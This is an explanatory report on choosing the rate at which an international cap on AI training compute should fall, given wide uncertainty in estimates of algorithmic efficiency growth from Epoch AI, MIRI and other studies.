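# How fast an international training-compute cap should fall when algorithmic efficiency is uncertain

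## What a falling compute cap is and why its rate must be chosen

A compute cap is a legal limit on the computation that a developer may use to train one artificial intelligence (AI) model. Several proposed international agreements include one, usually to prevent or delay systems that the drafters consider catastrophically dangerous. Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so a fixed cap permits more capable models every year. A falling cap is one that the parties lower over time to offset this. How fast it should fall depends on how fast training is becoming more efficient, and estimates of this differ widely.

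### What the cap counts, and why it counts compute

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them as a computer processes data. Nearly all of this work is arithmetic on floating-point numbers, so it is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model, while a chip's speed is measured in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion FLOP per second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. At that rate, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would need about 5,300 A100s for a week, and more in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

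These agreements limit training compute as a proxy for capability, which their drafters would rather limit directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) acknowledge this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that prohibits training above 10^24 FLOP. They use compute because nobody can confidently predict before training what a system will be able to do. The link between compute and capability is empirical. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, by which models trained with more compute predict data with less error (a lower "loss"), and lower loss tends to go with greater capability. Heim and Koessler add that a developer can estimate training compute before training starts, that the calculation costs little, and that an outside party such as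 a cloud provider can check the figure without learning trade secrets.

Heim and Koessler are cautious about relying on this proxy. They recommend compute thresholds as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, which is roughly how the European Union's AI Act uses its threshold of 10^25 FLOP. An outright prohibition relies more heavily on the proxy, which also has known gaps. By the estimates Heim and Koessler cite, improvements made after the main training run can be worth as much as a 5× to 20× increase in training compute. They would still leave this later work out of the count because it uses little compute and developers repeat it many times, while Scher and colleagues include it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists two further gaps. A finished model can become more capable by computing for longer on each question, and developers can train a model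 using little compute to imitate one that required much more.

One current alternative is to limit loss directly. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on the loss their models reach in the first stage of training, and Kaplan (2026) responds to this proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Such a limit would not need a schedule to keep up with better algorithms, because a more efficient method lowers loss immediately. But it would miss gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve science problems, among other things. Loss is also harder for an outsider to check than a count of operations, which matters between states that do not trust each other.

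### Why a fixed cap loosens

Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, attribute the drop to AI chips, whose price-performance doubled about every two years, and to better algorithms, which halved the compute needed every nine months. Over four years, chips improved about 4× and algorithms about 40×, or 160× together, close to the 200× drop in cost.

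Only algorithmic progress erodes a cap written in FLOP. Cheaper chips do not change how many operations the law allows, though they let more people afford them. Heim and Pilz distinguish two consequences of rising efficiency. The "access effect" is that a given level of performance takes less investment each year, so more actors can reach it. The "performance effect" is that a given investment yields more performance each year. The performance effect loosens a cap, because a developer who trains at the legal limit gets a better model than last year's.

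The pattern holds for language models too. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures progress in both ways, as less compute for the same capability and as more capability for the same compute, and notes that OpenAI's GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, with roughly a fifth of the training compute. (One month of progress cannot explain a gap that size. Developers evidently differ in efficiency at any given moment, which is one reason the trend is hard to measure.)

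Finke (2026) argues in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that a limit on training compute does not pause AI development, even if it is below what developers commonly use, because training data and algorithms keep improving. Finke is writing about how an agreement should end, and describes the parties relaxing it by raising the limit in steps once certain conditions hold. But if algorithmic efficiency is growing, keeping the limit fixed already relaxes the agreement without any decision by the parties.

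Early in the debate, in March 2023, Yudkowsky (2023) called for a worldwide ceiling on training compute that would fall over the years "to compensate for more efficient training algorithms", in the TIME article *Pausing AI developments isn't enough*. That October, *Taking control* (2023) proposed a global cap whose signatories would meet at least once a year to discuss changing it. A month later, Miotti (2023) drafted treaty language in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, with a starting limit of 10^24 FLOP and a yearly review conference. Miotti recognises in the draft that dangerous systems will take less compute over time, because of better algorithms and other improvements such as new prompting techniques. None of these documents gives a rate at which the cap should fall. Scher and colleagues don't give one either; they let a technical body change the thresholds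 but set no timetable.

### From halving time to drift

Researchers usually express efficiency gains as a halving time, the number of months it takes for the compute needed to reach a fixed capability to fall by half. With a halving time of h months, the compute needed falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) each year, which is called the annual efficiency factor. The usual estimate, fitted to the record of past language models, is a halving time of eight months, which gives 2^1.5, or 2.8× a year. Published intervals run from under two months to almost two years. Because the halving time is in the exponent, a difference of a few months changes the annual factor far more when the halving time is short. Shortening it from five months to two raises the factor from 5.3× to 64×, while shortening it from 22 months to 14 raises the factor only from 1.5× to 1.8×.

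Such rates are easier to compare on a logarithmic scale, where they can be added and subtracted. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 2.8× a year is 0.45 orders of magnitude a year.

Two more quantities connect efficiency to the cap. The effective cap is the legal cap multiplied by the efficiency gained since the agreement's start date. Suppose the legal cap has come down to 10^23 FLOP while training has become ten times more efficient. Developers can then build what would have taken 10^24 FLOP at the start, and the effective cap is 10^24. The other quantity is drift. If the decline rate is the factor by which the schedule lowers the cap each year, drift is the true growth in efficiency minus the decline rate, with both in orders of magnitude a year. Positive drift means that the cap is loosening in effect, even though the legal number is falling. After t years:

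effective cap = starting cap × (annual efficiency factor ÷ decline rate)^t = starting cap × 10^(drift × t)

For example, the parties might start a cap at 10^24 FLOP and lower it for three years, assuming that the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months. Thirty-six months contain 4.5 halvings, so the cap would fall by a factor of 2^4.5, or 22.6, to about 4.4 × 10^22 FLOP. If the assumption is right, efficiency will have risen by the same factor and the effective cap will still be 10^24 FLOP.

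Now suppose the true halving time was five months. After 7.2 halvings, efficiency has risen 147×, and the effective cap is 6.5× too loose, at 6.5 × 10^24. For comparison, Scher and colleagues put the training compute of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model released in 2025, at about 4 × 10^24. If the true halving time was 14 months, efficiency has risen only 5.9×, and the effective cap is about a quarter of the intended level. If it was two months, efficiency has risen more than 260,000× and the cap is over 11,000× too loose, so it no longer limits anything.

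| True halving time | Annual efficiency factor | Orders of magnitude a year | Drift under an eight-month schedule | Effective cap after three years, relative to the intended level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64× | 1.81 | +1.35 | about 11,600× |
| 5 months | 5.3× | 0.72 | +0.27 | 6.5× |
| 8 months | 2.8× | 0.45 | 0 | 1× |
| 14 months | 1.8× | 0.26 | −0.19 | 0.26× |
| 22 months | 1.5× | 0.16 | −0.29 | 0.14× |

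Even if efficiency stopped improving on the day the agreement began, this schedule could not push the effective cap below 1/22.6 of the intended level in three years. If efficiency improved faster than the schedule assumes, there would be no such limit on how far the effective cap could rise above the intended level.

The formula also assumes that efficiency grows smoothly, but it sometimes jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2 on its own. A cap that halves every eight months takes 23 months to fall that far. A second invention of that size, on top of the ordinary trend, would leave the cap nearly two years behind efficiency gains.

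### The floor and the runway

Lowering a cap further has little effect by itself once the training it permits fits on hardware too small for anyone to monitor. That level is the cap's floor, and figures from Scher and colleagues allow a rough estimate of it. They would require monitoring for any cluster larger than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and few individuals own that many. By their calculation, 16 H100s would need two years to carry out 10^24 FLOP of training but only 7.3 days for 10^22, so a cap of 10^22 would be much easier to evade on an unmonitored cluster than a cap of 10^24.

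The runway is the time a schedule takes to go from the starting cap to the floor. From 10^24 to 10^22 is two orders of magnitude, so the runway in years is two divided by the decline rate in orders of magnitude a year. A cap that halves every eight months gets there in about 4.4 years. One that falls 10× a year takes 2 years, and one that falls 50× a year takes 14 months. Both of these faster rates are within the range of estimates for efficiency growth that *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) reports, which runs from 3× to 60× a year.

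The floor is uncertain, and 10^22 FLOP may be too low. Someone willing to wait ten weeks could reach 10^23 FLOP on the same 16 chips, and if that is the real floor, every runway given above is half as long. Developers may also learn to spread one training run over many small clusters. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors may therefore have to monitor even relatively small data centres.

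The parties could respond by monitoring smaller clusters, which would lower the floor. Scher and colleagues mention eight H100s as a possible next step, but they expect clusters to become quite hard to find somewhere below 100 chips. They add that if efficiency grows 3× a year, the largest cluster that can safely go unmonitored shrinks by 3× a year. A 16-chip limit would therefore fall below two chips in two years. Barnett argues that governing AI through compute would probably no longer be feasible if a single consumer graphics card were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

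A faster schedule keeps the effective cap tighter while it lasts, but it leaves less time before the cap can fall no further. It does not delay the date when small hardware is enough to train a dangerous model, because that date depends on the true rate of efficiency growth, which the schedule does not control.

Governments could try to slow the growth in algorithmic efficiency. Scher and colleagues would ban research that makes AI training more efficient, and Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months will probably need some restriction of this kind. But a ban would make the rate harder to choose in one respect. If it works, a cap based on the historical halving time would fall faster than necessary. If researchers evade it, or AI systems take over much of the research, that cap could fall too slowly. The parties would still have to write a rate into the agreement, or leave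 the choice to a body facing the same problem, without knowing whether the true halving time is closer to two months or twenty-two.

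## The eight-month halving time and its confidence intervals

The eight-month halving time comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of published language models by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. Most of them worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They gathered test scores, mostly from other researchers' papers, rather than training models for comparison. They then estimated how much of the improvement came from more parameters and data, and how much from better methods.

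### From test scores to a halving time

Ho and colleagues started with about 410 models from 226 papers. Each model had a perplexity score on at least one of three standard collections of English text: WikiText-103 and WikiText-2, which both consist of Wikipedia articles, and the Penn Treebank. Perplexity equals e^L, where L is the model's loss on that text. The method also needs each model's publication date, number of parameters and amount of training data. They had all of this for 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023. In the main analysis, they kept at most three models from any one paper, since near-copies would make the estimate look more certain than it was.

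Their starting point was a scaling law from 2022, known as the Chinchilla law:

L = E + A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β

N is the number of parameters, and D is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The second term is the extra loss from having too few parameters, and the third is that from having too little data. A and B set the size of these terms, and the exponents α and β set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

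By this law, two models with the same N and D have the same loss, even if one appeared ten years after the other. Ho and colleagues therefore let both terms shrink with time:

L = E + (A ÷ N^αparam) × e^(−αyear × (Y − Y0)) + (B ÷ D^βdata) × e^(−βyear × (Y − Y0))

Y is the model's publication date in years, and Y0 is a fixed reference year. The exponents αparam and βdata do the work of α and β in the original law. The new constants, αyear and βyear, measure how fast each term shrinks per year while N and D stay the same. A year of progress then has the same effect as some increase in parameters or data. The time progress takes to be worth a doubling of parameters (T_N) or of data (T_D), in years, is:

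T_N = ln 2 × αparam ÷ αyear

T_D = ln 2 × βdata ÷ βyear

Training compute is roughly 6 × N × D, so the two growth rates add up:

1 ÷ T_C = 1 ÷ T_N + 1 ÷ T_D

T_C is the halving time. (Ho and colleagues call it the doubling time of "effective compute", which is the same number.)

In the revised version of their paper, Ho and colleagues estimate βdata at 0.030 and βyear at 0.038. Doubling the training data therefore shrinks the data term by about 2.1%, while a year of progress shrinks it by about 3.7%, so a year is worth about 1.8 doublings of data. For parameters, αyear is almost zero (−0.001), so nearly all the measured progress appears as better use of data. The total is about 1.8 doublings of compute a year, or a halving time of 6.6 months. The paper's median is 6.1 months, which differs slightly because it comes from many repeated fits and because the printed constants are rounded.

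The same arithmetic helps explain why the estimate is imprecise. Loss responds so weakly to extra data that a small error in βdata changes the halving time a great deal. With the other constants held fixed, raising βdata from 0.020 to 0.050, the ends of its 90% interval, lengthens the halving time from 4.4 months to 11.

The test scores are noisy too. Ho and colleagues estimate that a year of progress lowers perplexity by about 10%. Differences in how researchers prepare the test text can change perplexity by about as much, and switching from whole words to parts of words cut it by about 30% in one older model. Ho and colleagues think the trend is too large for such changes to explain. They also warn that developers adopted better algorithms and larger budgets at the same time, which makes the two effects hard to separate.

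Nobody knows the correct form of the law, so the study compared 15 versions. In some, only data efficiency or only parameter efficiency improves over time. In others, each test collection has its own rate of progress, or the exponents themselves change. The study fitted each version with six strengths of a penalty that keeps the constants small, which made 90 specifications. It compared these by leave-one-out cross-validation, which means fitting a specification to every language model but one, predicting the score of the one left out, and repeating this for each model in turn.

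Their preferred specification gives each test collection its own A and B but assumes a single rate of progress. Its predictions account for about 91% of the variation in the held-out scores. A specification with a separate rate for each collection had a slightly smaller average squared error (0.042 against 0.048), but they chose the first because it gives one rate and has fewer constants. In almost every specification they set E to zero because they could not estimate it reliably from their data.

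Ho and colleagues report cross-validation errors of about 0.057 to 0.065 for the two specifications with no algorithmic progress, and of 0.042 to 0.050 for most of those with progress. This gap is clear evidence that algorithms improved. But the specifications that include progress predict almost equally well, so cross-validation gives little reason to prefer one of their halving times to another.

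### Two versions of the paper

Ho and colleagues posted a preprint in March 2024 and published the revised version at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, later that year. Both abstracts give a halving time of about eight months, but with quite different confidence intervals.

| Estimate | Median halving time | Interval | Annual efficiency factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preprint, preferred specification | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) | 2.7× (1.8× to 6.3×) |
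| Preprint, ten best specifications pooled | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 (95%) | 2.9× (1.6× to 256×) |
| NeurIPS, preferred specification | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) | 3.9× (2.1× to 12×) |
| NeurIPS, preferred specification, wider interval | 6.1 months | 2.4 to 14.8 (apparently 95%) | 3.9× (1.8× to 32×) |
| NeurIPS, specifications pooled | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 (90% or 95%) | 3.0× (1.4× to 133×) |
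| NeurIPS, specifications pooled, wider interval | 7.5 months | 0.9 to 24.6 (apparently 95%) | 3.0× (1.4× to 10,300×) |

The range of "under two months to almost two years" is the pooled NeurIPS interval. Ho and colleagues call it a 90% confidence interval in their abstract but a 95% interval in their results section.

The abstract is probably right. A footnote in the appendix gives wider ranges for both NeurIPS estimates without stating their confidence level. Its range for the preferred specification is 2.4 to 14.8 months, and a table elsewhere in the appendix gives almost the same range (2.6 to 14.8), labeled as the 2.5th to 97.5th percentile. The footnote's ranges are therefore most likely 95% intervals. If so, the pooled estimate has a 95% interval of 0.9 to 24.6 months and a 90% interval of 1.7 to 22.5 months.

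In the appendix, Ho and colleagues attribute the changes between versions to correcting errors after rechecking their data and to changing how they pooled the specifications. The preprint pooled the ten best combinations of specification and penalty strength. The NeurIPS version pools nearly all of the 15 specifications, each at its best penalty strength, to better show how much the estimate depends on the choice of specification. This includes some that predict slightly less well.

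The switch from 95% to 90% intervals hides part of the effect. It makes the preferred specification's interval in the main text appear to narrow, from 4.5–14.3 months to 3.3–11.3. At the 95% level the interval widened, almost entirely because the fast end moved from 4.5 months to 2.4. This raises the annual efficiency gain at the fast end from 6.3× to 32×.

The preferred specification's estimate has also moved, to 6.1 months, so "about eight months" now describes only the pooled median of 7.5. If 6.1 is right, a cap that halves every eight months would be 2.6 times too loose after three years. Epoch AI's plain-language summary reflects neither change and still gives the preprint's interval of 5 to 14 months.

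The preferred specification may itself be on the slow side. The NeurIPS appendices rerun it with different treatments of the data, and nearly every rerun gives a shorter median:

- 5.7 months using only models trained on a collection's training text and not its test text
- 5.5 months after allowing for vocabulary size
- 5.4 months with E included
- 4.5 months after allowing for similarities between models from the same paper
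- 1.7 to 5.8 months under other definitions of training data, such as counting text again each time a model rereads it

The last group is the least reliable. One of its intervals includes negative halving times, which would mean that algorithms had got worse, and the authors see strong reasons to doubt a definition that gives full credit for rereading. But the reruns as a whole do not support rounding 6.1 months up to eight. The support for a longer halving time comes from the other specifications and from a cruder method, in which the authors tracked how much compute later models needed to match a well-known model's score. They did this for two well-known models and got halving times of 11.7 and 16.6 months.

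### Doubts about the fast end

Ho and colleagues write in a footnote that there is "reason to be sceptical of" the short halving times in their intervals, which they include for transparency. The footnote cites a section for the explanation, but the reference is broken and no such section appears. The closest thing to an explanation is in the list of limitations, where they warn that sparse data can produce "noisy or unrealistic estimates of progress", wording they added after the preprint.

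The shortest halving times imply implausibly large gains. At 7.5 months per halving, the compute needed for a given performance would have fallen about 22,000× between 2014 and 2023. The authors are wary of even that total, because their data show no single gain as large as 10,000×. At 1.7 months per halving, the fall would have been about 10^19, so performance that needed 10^22 FLOP with 2014 methods would have needed under 1,000 FLOP in 2023, which is absurd. Even 3.3 months, the fast end for the preferred specification, implies a fall of seven billion times, enough for one A100 chip to do the same training in less than a hundredth of a second.

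The slow end has a similar problem. A halving time of 22.5 months implies a total gain of only 28× over the nine years, yet Ho and colleagues cite a finding that a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61× less compute. That is a single test, but it makes an average as slow as 22.5 months hard to believe.

If efficiency gains carry over from one scale to another, these calculations make both ends of the pooled interval unlikely as averages for 2014 to 2023. They do not rule out a halving time of two or three months over a shorter period, which matters because a falling cap might last only a few years.

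"Algorithmic progress in language models" leaves out of its pooled estimate a specification that gives very short halving times, of about one to five months. This specification makes loss depend on total compute alone, without separating parameters from data. The paper excludes it mainly for the good reason that it treats a model with one parameter and 10^24 tokens of training data as equal to a model with 10^12 parameters and 10^12 tokens.

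Ho and colleagues also argue that this specification predicts held-out scores far worse than any other. That was true in the preprint, where its error was about 0.72, against 0.05 for the rest. The NeurIPS version repeats the claim, but the error is now 0.055, which is lower than the errors of the two specifications without progress. The remaining reason to exclude this specification is therefore its unrealistic form.

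### What the intervals cover and what they leave out

A procedure for computing 90% confidence intervals should capture the true value in about 90% of repeated samples if its assumptions hold. Ho and colleagues used bootstrapping. They drew 100 new datasets at random from the original one, refitted the specification to each, and looked at the spread of the results. For the preferred specification, the interval covers only sampling error, which is the uncertainty from having this set of language models rather than another. With 100 draws, each end of a 95% interval depends on the two or three most extreme results, which may be why the fast end is 2.4 months in one place and 2.6 in another.

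The pooled interval also covers some uncertainty about the form of the law, but it treats the chosen forms as equally credible. They all rely on perplexity on the same three collections, and nearly all assume a steady exponential trend. Pooling does not correct for errors in these shared assumptions.

Both intervals leave out several things that matter to a cap. One is post-training, the work done on a model after it has learned to predict text. Epoch AI describes it as another key driver of performance, but the study excludes it. Post-training improvements add to the efficiency growth that a cap has to offset, so excluding them makes the halving time too long.

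The fitted law also misses differences between developers, because it uses only a model's publication date to measure how good its algorithms are. It would treat a gap like the fivefold one between GPT-5 and Grok 4 almost entirely as noise. The fitted trend is therefore close to that of a typical published model, whereas a cap has to hold back the most efficient developer. A constant lead would mean only that the starting cap was too high, but a growing lead would make the halving time wrong as well. The dataset also has to exclude models whose developers do not publish the number of parameters or the amount of data, which leading companies now often keep secret.

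The sample also consists mostly of small models. About 80% of those with known training compute used between 4 × 10^17 and 10^22 FLOP, while the proposed caps start at 10^24 FLOP. Ho and colleagues warn that the gain from an innovation can depend on the scale of training.

Finally, the data cover only 2012 to 2023, so the confidence intervals can't account for later changes, such as AI systems taking over part of the research. The authors tested for a change of pace within the data by allowing one rate before a given year and another after it, for each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was faster after the dividing year every time, but the difference was large only for 2017. They say that the test is too weak to detect modest changes. They also note that future progress could be slower if researchers have already found the easiest improvements, or faster if investment grows.

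### Why the fast end matters more to a cap

Measured in months, the confidence intervals seem wider on the slow-progress side than on the fast side. The preprint's preferred estimate is 8.4 months, with an interval that extends 3.9 months on the fast side and 5.9 on the slow side. The pooled NeurIPS estimate is 7.5 months, with an interval that extends 5.8 months on the fast side and 15 on the slow side.

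How fast a cap should fall depends on the rate of efficiency growth, which is inversely proportional to the halving time. When the estimates are converted to rates, the wider side of each confidence interval switches from slow to fast. The preprint's estimate is 0.43 orders of magnitude a year, with an interval extending 0.37 above and 0.18 below. The pooled estimate is 0.48, with an interval extending 1.64 above and 0.32 below, so the fast side is five times as wide. This is why the eight-month schedule in the earlier three-year example could end up over 11,000× too loose but only about 7× too tight.

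Averaging halving times can therefore mislead. Suppose the true halving time is equally likely to be 4 months or 12. The average is 8 months, which corresponds to a rate of 2.8× a year. But the two possible rates are 8× and 2×, and their average on a logarithmic scale is 4×, the rate for a halving time of 6 months. A median avoids this problem because the median halving time converts to the median rate. Ho and colleagues report medians, but readers who combine estimates from several studies should convert them to rates before averaging.

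To keep pace with algorithmic progress even at the fast end of the pooled interval, a schedule would have to lower the cap by 2.1 orders of magnitude a year. The cap would then fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP in about 11 months, compared with more than four years if it halved every 7.5 months. The choice of schedule therefore depends heavily on how much weight the parties give to the fast end of the interval, which the authors doubt.

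### An earlier estimate from image classification

Two of the same researchers had already applied a similar method to image classifiers. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, used data on 124 models tested on ImageNet and estimated that the compute needed halves every nine months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. This figure is a mean, so it probably understates the average rate a little. The two studies use different data and tasks, but they share authors and much of their method, so they could also share the same mistakes. That would weaken the support that the nine-month estimate is often taken to give the eight-month figure. The interval around the nine-month estimate is also almost as wide as the pooled one for language models.

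Erdil and Besiroglu's most useful result for a cap concerns the choice of performance threshold. An earlier study had fixed the threshold at the accuracy of AlexNet, a leading classifier from 2012, and found a halving time of 16 months. To show how much such estimates depend on the threshold, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated the halving time at five levels of accuracy:

| Accuracy to be matched | Halving time | Annual efficiency factor |
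|---|---|---|
| 60% | 7.7 months | 2.9× |
| 70% | 7.5 months | 3.0× |
| 80% | 6.7 months | 3.5× |
| 84% | 5.4 months | 4.7× |
| 88% | 0.67 months | about 250,000× |

The saving from newer methods looks modest at an easy threshold, which older methods could reach with somewhat more compute. It looks enormous at a hard threshold because older methods might need an almost unlimited amount of compute to match the accuracy of the best recent models. The figure for 88% mostly reflects this limit of the older methods, so a schedule should not be based on it.

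Language models show some of the same sensitivity. In the preprint, Ho and colleagues tracked the compute needed to match particular models. They got a halving time of 14.9 months for Megatron-LM and 5.9 months for GPT-2, even though the ranges of loss used for the two models overlapped. The harder target again gave the faster rate.

A compute cap also has a threshold, which is the capability the parties want to keep out of reach. If that capability is at or beyond the current frontier, it is hard to reach with existing methods, and an average over a decade of mostly easier targets may understate how quickly the compute needed to reach it will fall.

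## What later estimates add to the uncertainty

The data behind the eight-month halving time end in 2023 and show only how well language models predict text. Later estimates use models released up to 2025, and most judge them by benchmarks, which are standard tests of skills such as mathematics and programming. Most of these studies find faster progress, with central estimates between about 2× and 60× a year. Much of the spread comes from limited data, and the rest from the studies measuring different things, only some of which matter to a cap.

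### Estimates from benchmarks and task lengths

A single benchmark is a poor guide to long-run progress, because weak models fail almost every question and strong ones soon answer almost all of them. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* therefore combines 38 benchmarks into one scale. It gives each AI model a capability score and each benchmark a difficulty score, using the values that best fit 1,324 test results from 179 models. OpenAI's GPT-4 scores 1.60 on this scale and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

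They then related capability to training compute:

C = k × ln F + b

C is a model's capability score and F is its training compute. The slope k shows how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the model's algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, the annual efficiency factor is e^(Δb ÷ k).

To estimate k, the authors needed groups of models that shared the same algorithms and data but used different amounts of compute. They had enough results for three groups, all from Meta's LLaMA series, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, which gives an annual efficiency factor of about 6×. But the three families give very different answers on their own:

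| Family | k | Rise in b per year | Annual efficiency factor (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

A low k raises the estimate in two ways. If extra compute adds little capability, better algorithms and data must account for more of the improvement, so Δb is larger. The formula also divides Δb by k, so a smaller k gives a larger result. From LLaMA 2 to LLaMA 3.1, k falls by 40% and Δb ÷ k more than doubles. The range of 1× to 50× therefore depends heavily on how capability happened to vary with compute among twelve models from one company. The authors are suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 result because it is far above earlier estimates, but they found no strong reason to leave it out.

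The 6× estimate follows the most capable models at each date, some of which may have ranked there because of a large budget. The same paper also followed the models with the highest b, which made the best use of their compute, and found about 9× a year, with estimates from 3× to 40×.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability by time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given success rate. METR, which researches and evaluates AI models, tracks this measure. Time horizons and training compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025, and the paper models time horizon as the joint result of compute and algorithms. Epoch AI lists the paper's estimate of efficiency growth as 3× a year, with a 95% interval of 2× to 40×. The central figure matches that of the 2024 study, even though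 the measure of capability is quite different. The top of the interval is again more than ten times the central figure.

### Catch-up progress

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), Aaron Scher, first author on the MIRI draft agreement, studies how fast catch-up progress happens. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reproduce a capability that some model has already reached. Scher distinguishes it from frontier progress, which is the gain in efficiency among developers trying to go beyond every existing model.

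Scher combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with capability scores from Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, for models released from 2023 to 2025. For each level of capability, he kept only the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line through them to estimate how fast the required compute fell. The median rate across levels was 16× a year, a halving time of 2.9 months. He also averaged the rates, weighting each level by his own judgment, and got 1.76 orders of magnitude a year, or about 60×, a halving time of two months. He forecast 20× for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

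A commenter on the full version of Scher's post objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3. Many people believe their developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods. A line that starts from a wasteful model falls steeply, because the next developer can save a lot of compute by avoiding the waste. Scher replied that three lower capability levels, whose lines do not include these models, still show falls of 16× to 26× a year, and the commenter accepted those rates as reasonable, if perhaps slightly high. The median of 16× therefore still seems fairly reliable. The average of 60× looks less reliable, because a few extreme slopes can pull an average up, and the line for one capability level implies a rate of 30,000× a year.

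The commenter also pointed out that newer "reasoning" models need less training compute partly because they use more compute to answer each question, so the fall in training compute overstates the fall in total compute. This is a fair criticism of using training compute to estimate total compute, but it matters much less for a cap on training compute, which does not limit the compute used to answer questions.

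### Where such large gains could come from

Anson Ho, the first author of the 2024 study, reviewed the evidence in February 2026 for Epoch AI's newsletter and found the fastest estimated rates hard to explain. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model, came out almost six years after OpenAI's GPT-2. If efficiency had improved 10× a year, training would have become about a million times more efficient in that time, yet the two models' designs are not very different.

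Better data could explain much of the gap. Developers used to train on raw text from the web. They now filter it heavily, add synthetic text written by other models, and choose both to suit the tasks they care about. They also use distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's capability with 3% of its training compute, a reduction of more than 30×. Some of this reduction arises because the usual count leaves out the compute that went into the larger model. Ho doubts that data explains everything, since some studies, including *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, try to exclude distilled models and still find rapid progress.

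Another possible explanation is that some inventions save proportionally more compute in larger training runs. To investigate this, Hans Gundlach and colleagues trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of language model, with different amounts of compute (*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, 2025). According to Ho's review, the transformer was 6.3× more efficient than the LSTM at 10^15 FLOP and 26× more efficient at 3 × 10^16. If the trend continues to 10^23 FLOP, the total gain at that scale is over 20,000×, or 2.23× a year.

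If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the other studies are partly wrong about what they measured. Developers were training larger models every year, and so got more and more out of existing inventions. Most of the 20,000× comes from two changes, the switch from LSTMs to transformers and a new balance between parameters and training data that developers adopted in 2022. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes the second change as the correction of a mistake. That correction can't be repeated, so an average that includes it may overstate future progress.

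These experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP (below 10^17 for the LSTMs), so the figure for 10^23 is an extrapolation across at least five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues also left out post-training and relied on other studies for the contribution of better data. Ho accepts that scale matters but still thinks the true rate is well above 2.23×. One reason is that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and gains from scale cannot easily explain that improvement.

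### Other reasons for the disagreement

Post-training is probably the largest omission. Even the later studies capture only part of it, because developers publish little about how much compute it takes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. They had roughly the same loss after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but their capability scores were 127 and 149 (on a different scale from the one above). Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, so a study based on pretraining loss would find almost no progress between the two. Ho cites an estimate that the first reasoning models improved efficiency roughly 10× on tests of science and mathematics.

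Benchmarks can also overstate progress. Developers may train a model specifically to do well on them, so that its scores improve faster than its usefulness. Ho guesses that this effect is modest, since models carry over some of what they learn to other tasks, but admits to having no precise way to measure it.

The studies also treat developers differently. The 2024 study assumed that all developers are equally efficient at any given time, which Ho now regards as "clearly false". This error could bias the estimate in either direction. Parker Whitfill has argued that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the published one, which on a logarithmic scale would reduce 3× a year to about 1.1×.

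Finally, any one calculation often relies on very little data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* includes an alternative method that compares models directly, and its results range from 2× to 400× a year. A simpler comparison in Ho's review gives an implied rate near the low end, at 2× to 5× a year. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as the much older GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho converted the gap in scores into a saving in compute using the relationship between pretraining compute and MMLU scores among GPT models without reasoning training.

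Ho's best guess, counting all training compute including post-training, is 10× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. This is a judgment rather than the output of a statistical model, and Ho says it could change from one day to the next. It is still useful for drafting a cap because it accounts for most of the problems above and includes post-training, which the MIRI draft counts towards its limit.

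### Which rate a cap has to offset

For a cap, the rate that matters is how quickly compute falls along the cheapest route to a dangerous capability, whichever developer finds it.

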